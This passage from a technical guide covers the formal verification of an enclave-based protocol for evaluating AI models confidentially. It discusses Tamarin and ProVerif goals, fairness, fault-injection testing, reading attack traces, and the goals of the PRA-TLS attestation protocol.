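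If nobody can fix the randomness, the parties can define how close two outputs must be. Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, reruns a step several times and accepts the original output if its median distance from the new ones is within a threshold. In tests on a question-answering system, a fixed threshold accepted 44 of 45 honest repetitions and rejected 104 of 105 answers to a different question. But it also accepted 27 of 29 made-up answers to the right question, even with five reruns. More reruns don't help, because they measure the distance more precisely without changing it. Setting a separate threshold for each execution rejected 19 of the 29 without rejecting any honest answers, while the best fixed threshold that rejected no honest answers rejected only 9.

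An evaluation could measure distance as the difference between two scores. The MMLU scores that Schnabl and colleagues got for a single model varied enough that the threshold would have to be fairly wide. D could then raise a score by any amount within the threshold without failing the check.

### Whether both sides get the result

The enclave in the example sends the signed result to D and E at the same time. If D also operates the machine, it can read its own copy and then decide whether to let E's through. The parties would prefer a fair protocol, in which either both get the result or neither does.

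Tudorache and colleagues leave fairness out of their taxonomy because they regard it as a combination of simpler properties. Half of it is an ordinary trace property, that nobody gets the result before the other side's copy is available. The example can achieve this with the help of the public log. Let q be the result together with the enclave's signature, and suppose that D and E have included encryption keys pkD and pkE in their submissions:

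```
X → log:     aenc((yD, yE), pkL)
             yD = aenc(q, pkD)
             yE = aenc(q, pkE)
log → D, E:  yD, yE
```

The outer encryption under the log's key pkL is essential because, without it, D could take yD off the network, decrypt it and block the rest of the message.

The claim needs two new events. The enclave records `Signed(q, yE)` before it sends the message, and the log records `Posted(yE)` just before it publishes the copies. E's half of the claim is then:

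```
If Signed(q, yE) occurs and the attacker learns q,
then Posted(yE) occurred before the attacker learned q,
unless CorruptLog or BreakP(P) occurs.
```

`CorruptLog` now also gives the attacker the log's decryption key. The claim holds even if D is dishonest. D's half is the same, with yD in place of yE. The claim uses q because the attacker already knows every score on the list, so only the signed result can be unknown to it.

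Fairness also requires that E eventually receive its copy. A drafter could write that whenever `AcceptD` occurs, `AcceptE` also occurs at some time. This is a valid Tamarin formula, but Tamarin always finds a counterexample in which D accepts and the attacker then blocks every message to E. No change to the protocol can prevent this, so the drafter has to assume that certain messages, such as those between E and the log, eventually arrive and that honest parties don't stop halfway.

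*A Novel Approach for Reasoning about Liveness in Cryptographic Protocols* (2017) extends a process language so that users can state delivery claims of this kind, and translates the extended language into Tamarin's rules. The paper reports new attacks on two well-known fair exchange protocols and proves that repaired versions are fair and let the parties finish in time. It also proves that an industrial control protocol used by Siemens, SAP and ABB eventually delivers all messages in order.

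Trusted hardware can sometimes replace the third party. Pass, Shi and Tramer (2016) show in *Formal Abstractions for Attested Execution Secure Processors* that two parties can compute a result fairly if each has a secure processor with a trusted clock. If only one party has such a processor, fairness is impossible for functions in general. In the 2026 pilot, the developer's company operated the only enclave, so fairness would probably have required a third party such as the log.

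### Timing and memory access

A real enclave may take longer to answer a difficult question, and the operator can measure how long it takes or observe which parts of memory it uses. A trace includes neither the timing nor the memory use. Antonino and colleagues assume that such attacks are possible, but model them by letting the attacker extract secrets from any platform except those used in the session. `BreakP(P)` is similarly coarse, because the platform either keeps all its secrets or loses all its keys.

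The enclave can hide its running time by releasing every result at a fixed delay after the uploads. As with padding for message lengths, the verifier will not detect an implementation that omits the fixed delay.

### Ideal functionalities

An ideal functionality is a description of what a perfectly trustworthy third party would do. For an evaluation it might look like this:

```
Receive m from D, and tell the attacker its length.
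Receive h and t from E, and tell the attacker their lengths.
Compute r = eval(m, h, t).
If r is not on the list of allowed scores, stop.
Send r to D and to E, each when the attacker allows it.
```

A real protocol is secure if an attacker gains nothing from it that a simulated attacker couldn't also gain from the ideal version. This definition covers secrecy, the identity of the inputs and the correctness of the score, because `eval` is now an actual function. It also requires the drafter to specify everything that may leak to the attacker. If the drafter omits the lengths, the proof will fail, since real encryption generally reveals them. The last line explicitly leaves delivery unguaranteed, and a fair version would have to send r to both parties or to neither.

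Universal composability is the strongest form of this approach. A protocol that satisfies it keeps its guarantees when it becomes part of a larger system, which would be useful for an evaluation with a separate log and a later product check.

The enclave also needs an ideal version. Pass and colleagues provide one for attested execution in general, but a proof based on an ideal enclave can leave out weaknesses of real ones. *AGATE* therefore describes trusted hardware by the features an enclave can use and the attacks possible against it.

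The main drawback is that researchers usually write these proofs by hand, without a tool that searches for attacks. The definition can also permit too much. If the drafter omits the list of allowed scores, the `copy` harness gives E the weights even in the ideal version, so a protocol that also gives E the weights this way counts as secure.

### Game-based proofs

A game-based proof bounds the probability that an attacker with limited computing power wins a precisely defined game. In the usual game for signatures, a challenger generates a key pair and signs any messages the attacker chooses. The attacker wins by producing a valid signature on a message the challenger hasn't signed.

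Zain, Mähn and colleagues (2025), in *Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve*, use a stricter game for attestation reports, in which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on an already signed message. They restate the game as a comparison of two systems. The real system checks signatures in the ordinary way, and the ideal one accepts only message-signature pairs from its list of what it has signed. If no attacker can tell the systems apart, nobody can forge a signature. They then build attestation from signatures and prove that forging a report would require forging a signature. The program Rocq checks every step of the proof.

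A symbolic model simply assumes that nobody can forge a signature, whereas a game-based proof shows what this depends on. For E's claim of result integrity in the example, it might give a bound of roughly this form:

```
Pr[E accepts a score without a matching run]
   ≤  Pr[someone forges a report]
    + Pr[someone forges the enclave's signature on a result]
    + Pr[someone opens a commitment in two ways]
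```

The work of Zain and colleagues also shows how laborious this is. They could not prove the signature operations secure in their framework, so they had to assume it. Examining the individual operations of attestation, they found that these also need a collision-resistant hash function, a requirement that had not come up in the proof of the whole protocol. Their result covers only forged reports, and a proof for a full evaluation would also have to cover secrecy, two dishonest parties and the log.

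A project can use both methods. *LURK-T* (Shobiri, Pourali and colleagues, 2024) uses cryptographic proofs and ProVerif to analyse a TLS server that keeps its long-term keys inside an enclave. Its threat model assumes that nobody can corrupt the enclave, so using both methods does not make up for a weakness in the hardware.

### Properties of sets of runs

An information-flow property is a claim about several runs of a program taken together. The simplest kind compares two:

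```
For any two runs in which the attacker's inputs are the same
and the released score is the same,
the attacker observes the same things.
```

This resembles the equivalence claim for the test items, but it applies to the actual program and machine, so the attacker's observations can include running times and memory addresses.

A limit on how many bits a program leaks takes the same form but compares more runs. A program reveals at most log2(1001) bits if no 1,002 runs with the same attacker inputs all look different from one another to the attacker. Checking this directly requires comparing 1,002 runs at once, so it is much easier to prove that every released score is on the list of allowed scores and count the list by hand. That proof does not cover what the attacker learns from timing, which the direct check would include.

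*A Formal Foundation for Secure Remote Execution of Enclaves* (Subramanyan, Sinha and colleagues, 2017) models an idealised enclave platform facing an adversary whose abilities can be adjusted. It gives machine-checked proofs of the platform's integrity, confidentiality and secure measurement, and proves that Intel's SGX and MIT's Sanctum processor match the model for certain settings of the adversary. A reader can therefore see which attacks the proofs cover, whereas the symbolic model in the example assumes the whole platform is secure.

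However, the proof does not establish who submitted the weights or whether a result is old, so the parties would still need the trace properties. To cover timing and memory leaks in an evaluation, the proof would also have to include the inference software, the harness and the graphics processor, which would take far more work than modelling the enclave alone.

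## Testing whether the written goals mean what was intended

A verifier can report a goal as proved even though the proof is worthless, usually because the goal has the form "if X occurs, then Y occurred earlier" and X never occurs in the model.

The *Modeling Issues* chapter of the Tamarin manual shows how a modeling mistake can make a goal hold trivially. In its example, an initiator and a receiver share a key, and the initiator sends an encrypted message m. The receiver records `Secret(m)` when it decrypts the message, and the goal is that the attacker never learns any m recorded this way. If the drafter forgets to give the receiver its key, the receiver can't decrypt the message, so `Secret(m)` never occurs and Tamarin reports the goal as verified.

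A small mistake has the same effect in the evaluation protocol. Suppose the enclave signs its result as `(c, s, r, ...)`, but E's rule expects `(c, r, s, ...)`. E then rejects every result the enclave sends, so E's claims of result integrity and freshness both hold, even if the enclave makes up its scores.

The compromise clause can hide this mistake. After `BreakP(P)`, the attacker has the enclave's private key and can sign a result in the order E expects. `AcceptE` therefore occurs, but only in traces that the clause exempts.

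A restriction can also make a goal true automatically. Restrictions make Tamarin ignore certain traces, and the Tamarin Prover manual lists a common one that forbids an event from occurring twice with the same values. If a drafter applies it to `AcceptE`, E can never accept the same result twice in the model, even if the real protocol allows it.

### Checking that an honest run can finish

The easiest check is to read Tamarin's warnings. Tamarin warns if a goal mentions an event that no rule records, which is usually a spelling mistake. It also warns about rules that give a party abilities it shouldn't have, such as an enclave that reads a submission without holding sk. Such a rule could let the modeled enclave finish a run that the real enclave could not. The graphical interface doesn't always display warnings, so Tamarin's *Initial Example* suggests the option `--quit-on-warning`, which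 stops the tool at the first warning.

Next, the drafter should prove that a complete run exists. The keyword `exists-trace` makes a lemma true if at least one trace satisfies it:

```
lemma honest_run:
  exists-trace
  "Ex D E s m h t r com_m com_h com_t #i #j #k #u #v.
     SubmitW(D, E, s, m) @ i & SubmitT(D, E, s, h, t) @ j
   & Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) @ k
   & AcceptD(D, E, s, m, com_h, com_t, r) @ u
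   & AcceptE(D, E, s, com_m, h, t, r) @ v
   & not (D = E)
   & not (Ex A #x. Corrupt(A) @ x)
   & not (Ex P #x. BreakP(P) @ x)"
```

The last two lines rule out runs that finish only because the attacker has broken something. The line `not (D = E)` excludes runs in which one party plays both roles, which Tamarin may otherwise return. Leonard (2025) avoids this in a blog post by writing the names 'Alice' and 'Bob' into the lemma.

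If `honest_run` fails, the drafter can test one event at a time, starting with `SubmitW`, to find the step where the model gets stuck.

E's goals against a dishonest developer are tested only if E can accept a result after `Corrupt(D)`, so the drafter should also prove that a trace exists where this happens without `BreakP(P)`. D's goals need the same check with `Corrupt(E)`.

In ProVerif, the user can query the event `AcceptE` by itself. ProVerif then tries to prove that the event is unreachable, so the drafter wants the answer "false". A step can easily become unreachable. In an example from the *Automatic Cryptographic Protocol Verifier User Manual*, missing brackets place a process's last output behind a condition that can never be true.

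None of this shows that the protocol is secure. As *Automatic Verification of Correspondences* points out, ordinary testing cannot detect errors that appear only when an adversary is present.

### Breaking the protocol on purpose

The drafter can test whether a goal detects attacks by introducing a fault, predicting which goal should fail, and running the verifier again. The table uses the protocol and goals from the earlier sections.

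| Change to the model | Must fail | Should still hold |
|---|---|---|
| D uses a public constant as its nonce nD | `Start(D, nD)` came before `Ready(P, s)` | `Ready(P, s)` came before `SubmitW` |
| The report leaves out pk | `Ready(P, s)` came before `SubmitW`; secrecy of the weights | `SubmitW` came before `Ran` |
| The signed result leaves out com_m | E's result integrity | Secrecy of the weights |
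| D's submission leaves out E's name | `SubmitW` came before `Ran`; D's result integrity | `SubmitT` came before `Ran` |
| E is corrupt, and "`SubmitT` came before `Ran`" has no exception for it | `SubmitT` came before `Ran` | Secrecy of the weights |
| D is corrupt, and "`SubmitW` came before `Ran`" has no exception for it | `SubmitW` came before `Ran` | Secrecy of the test items; E's result integrity |
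| D accepts any measurement | `Ready(P, s)` came before `SubmitW`; secrecy of the weights | Secrecy of the test items |
| A new rule restores the enclave's `Waiting` state | One run per session | E accepts each run at most once |
| The enclave also publishes `hash(t)` | The equivalence claim for test sets with equal scores | Secrecy of the test items as a trace property |

The two rows about corruption change the goal, not the protocol, because the model already lets the attacker corrupt anyone. Once the exception for corruption is removed, the goal must fail, because an attacker who has E's key can submit a test in E's name. If the goal still holds, the corruption rule probably gives the attacker too little power. Secrecy of the weights should hold in the row where E is corrupt, because its compromise clause makes no exception for E's corruption.

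The drafter must run `honest_run` again after each change. Suppose the enclave stops putting nD into the report but D still checks for it. D then rejects every report and never submits its weights, so all of D's goals hold and the fault seems harmless. Replacing a value with a public constant on both sides is usually safer than deleting it.

If the honest run still finishes and no goal fails, one possible explanation is a missing goal. If the drafter has claimed that the report is fresh for D but forgotten to claim it for E, replacing nE with a constant makes no goal fail. Even E's result stays fresh, because its commitments contain random values that E chose for this session. But E may now upload its test items to an enclave that has been waiting for months, on a machine that the operator has had all that time to attack. Once the drafter adds the missing claim, the same replacement makes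 that claim fail.

The field may also be redundant, like the separate copy of c in the signed result. Removing that copy breaks no goal, which is the correct outcome.

Finally, the attacker in the model may be too weak. If every goal still holds when D accepts any measurement, the model probably lacks the rule that lets the cloud operator run its own software.

Goals that are expected to fail are worth keeping in the file. The Tamarin Prover manual does this for a small protocol that lacks perfect forward secrecy. It negates the secrecy goal and states the result as an `exists-trace` lemma, which Tamarin verifies by finding the attack. If a later edit accidentally prevents the attack in the model, the lemma will fail and alert the drafter.

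### One fault from message to trace

Take the fault that removes E's name from D's submission:

```
Before:  w = (D, E, s, m, x_m)
After:   w = (D, s, m, x_m)
```

The enclave can now check only that both submissions name the same D and s. It takes the evaluator's name from the evaluator's own submission. `honest_run` still succeeds, since honest parties behave as before. The goal that should fail is:

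```
lemma developer_submitted:
  "All D E s m h t r #i.
     Ran(D, E, s, m, h, t, r) @ i
     ==> (Ex #j. SubmitW(D, E, s, m) @ j)
       | (Ex #k. Corrupt(D) @ k)"
```

Tamarin looks for a counterexample. It starts from a `Ran` event with no matching `SubmitW` and no `Corrupt(D)`, then works backwards to see whether the rules allow such a run. They do:

1. D starts an evaluation with E and sends nD. The attacker sends a nonce in E's place.
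2. The enclave returns a genuine report. D checks it and submits its weights, intending them for E's test.
3. The attacker has the key of another evaluator, E2. It signs a harness and test items of its own with the names D and E2 and the session s.
4. The enclave finds the same D and s in both submissions and runs the evaluation.

The trace is:

```
Start(D, nD)
Ready(P, s)
Corrupt(E2)
SubmitW(D, E, s, m)
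Ran(D, E2, s, m, h, t, r)
```

It is easiest to read from the bottom. `Ran` is the event that violated the goal, so the reader can find the event that should match it and compare their values. `SubmitW` has the same D, s and m but a different evaluator, so the evaluator is the value that D's signature fails to protect.

Tamarin draws the attack as a graph. Solid black or grey arrows show where a protocol fact came from, red-orange arrows show the attacker extracting a value from a message, and dashed arrows show only the order of events. Round boxes mark the attacker's reasoning. D's submission should lead back to D's own rule, because the attacker forwarded it unopened. E2's submission should lead back to round boxes, and from there to the rule that revealed E2's key.

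The next check is whether a real attacker could perform every step. One could here, since D may well deal with evaluators it doesn't trust. The trace includes `Corrupt(E2)`, but the attack may not need a corrupt evaluator. To find out, the drafter can temporarily add `Corrupt(E)` to the exceptions, where E is the evaluator named in `Ran`. The goal still fails, because the attacker can direct an honest E2, who also wants to evaluate D's model, to the same enclave.

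If the run continues, D receives the result and accepts it as E's, so D's result integrity fails too. Restoring E's name should make both goals provable again. Real designs have had similar gaps. *Identity Crisis in Attested TLS for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) traces a diversion attack to evidence that omits the server's host name.

### What to do with each answer

| Answer | Tamarin | ProVerif | Next step |
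|---|---|---|---|
| Proved | `verified` | `true` | Check the honest run and the faults |
| Attack found | `falsified`, with a trace | `false`, usually with a trace | Follow the attack by hand |
| Cannot be proved | The equivalence mode may report only a potential attack | `cannot be proved` | Look for a real attack, or change the model or tool |
| No termination | The search continues | The search continues | Guide the search or simplify the model |

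For an `exists-trace` lemma, `verified` means that Tamarin found a trace that satisfies the lemma, and `falsified` means that none exists. If `honest_run` is `falsified`, the protocol cannot run to completion in the model; the result does not indicate an attack.

An attack may result from a flaw in the protocol, a goal that is too strong, or a model that gives the attacker something it wouldn't really have. For example, E is too strong if it requires a `SubmitW` event from a dishonest developer that never records one. The drafter should identify the cause before changing anything, because adding exceptions until the attack disappears can make the proof worthless.

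When ProVerif fails to prove a goal, it tries to build an attack trace, according to the tool's description reprinted by Gentoo, a Linux distribution. Sometimes it finds only a chain of deductions that it cannot turn into a run, and it reports that the goal "cannot be proved". This result leaves open whether the goal holds. The drafter should check whether the chain uses a single-use step twice, because ProVerif's translation doesn't fully track how often a step has happened. This problem is especially likely with the goal of one run per session. Tamarin is the better tool for that goal because its linear facts disappear after one use.

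Failed equivalence proofs need similar care. The Tamarin Prover manual explains that the tool tries to mirror each execution of one version in the other, and treats an execution it cannot mirror as a potential attack. The drafter should write down what the attacker sees and which comparison reveals the difference. If the enclave publishes `hash(t)`, the comparison is obvious: the attacker hashes a guess and compares. The following two outputs, where a and b are public, are a different matter:

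```
out(c, choice[a, b]) | out(c, choice[b, a])
```

The two outputs run in parallel, so this is the same false alarm that occurs when answers are published in random order. ProVerif pairs a with b and reports a difference that the attacker cannot see. The drafter can fix this by swapping the two outputs in one version, so that each value is paired with itself. If no such rearrangement works, the specification should list the goal as unproved.

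A search that doesn't end is not evidence for or against the goal. An older manual, hosted on the software archive Hackage, suggests limiting the depth of the proof or continuing by hand in the graphical interface. A limited search can find an attack, but if it reaches the limit without finding one, it proves nothing. The search order also matters a great deal. In an example from Tamarin's *Advanced Features*, the default order never finishes, another built-in order takes 162 steps, and a short script that sets what Tamarin tries first reduces the proof to 10.

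Helper lemmas can also shorten a proof, though Linker, Sprenger and colleagues (2025) note that finding useful ones takes ingenuity and expertise. Changing the search order or adding helper lemmas doesn't weaken the goal, as long as Tamarin verifies the lemmas too. Simplifying the protocol or adding restrictions is riskier, because the proof then covers fewer attacks. After any such change, the drafter should repeat the fault tests.

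### Goals and attacks in PRA-TLS

*PRA-TLS* pairs each of its goals with an attack. An ordinary application outside the enclave calls it and passes data in and out, so a malicious application can expose the data even if the enclave is genuine. The protocol therefore lets a remote verifier check both the enclave and the application. A trusted program called the Attester Daemon hashes the application's code, and a security chip called the TPM signs evidence about the machine and the code.

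| Goal | Attack | What Tamarin checked |
|---|---|---|
| G1: fresh evidence | Replay | The verifier issued the nonce earlier and accepts it only once |
| G2: intact evidence | Tampering | The daemon created evidence with the same values earlier |
| G3: authentic evidence | Forging | The same lemma as for G2 |
| G4: evidence from the right machine | Relay | The daemon's enclave and the application's enclave derived the same key, and the latter checked this before the verifier accepted |

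Tamarin verified all of these lemmas and two others, one on the order of the whole protocol and one on the secrecy of the derived key. It also found a complete run in the intended order, which the paper includes to show that the security lemmas don't hold merely because no run is possible.

The proof assumes that the firmware, the Linux kernel and the daemon are trustworthy. It treats TLS as a secure channel and leaves out enclave attestation, relying on earlier formal studies. One of those studies found vulnerabilities in RA-TLS, the protocol that PRA-TLS extends, so the secure channel is a substantial assumption. The printed lemmas contain no compromise clause, so they don't show which goals would still hold if a trusted component were compromised.

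The paper reports no tests with deliberately introduced faults, and two would be informative. The first is to leave the nonce out of the signed evidence. An attacker could then change the application and replay evidence from before the change. Both lemmas for G1 would still hold, because they mention only events that the verifier records, and the verifier did issue a new nonce and accept it once. The lemma for G2 should fail, because the daemon never created that evidence for that nonce. The G1 lemmas therefore don't rule out replay without the G2 lemma.

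The second fault would give two machines the same derived key. An attacker could then relay a request from one to the other, but the lemmas for G4 would still hold because their events contain the key but not the machine's name. Adding the name to the events and requiring the names to match would expose the relay. The ProVerif manual gives the general rule that adding arguments to events strengthens a goal.
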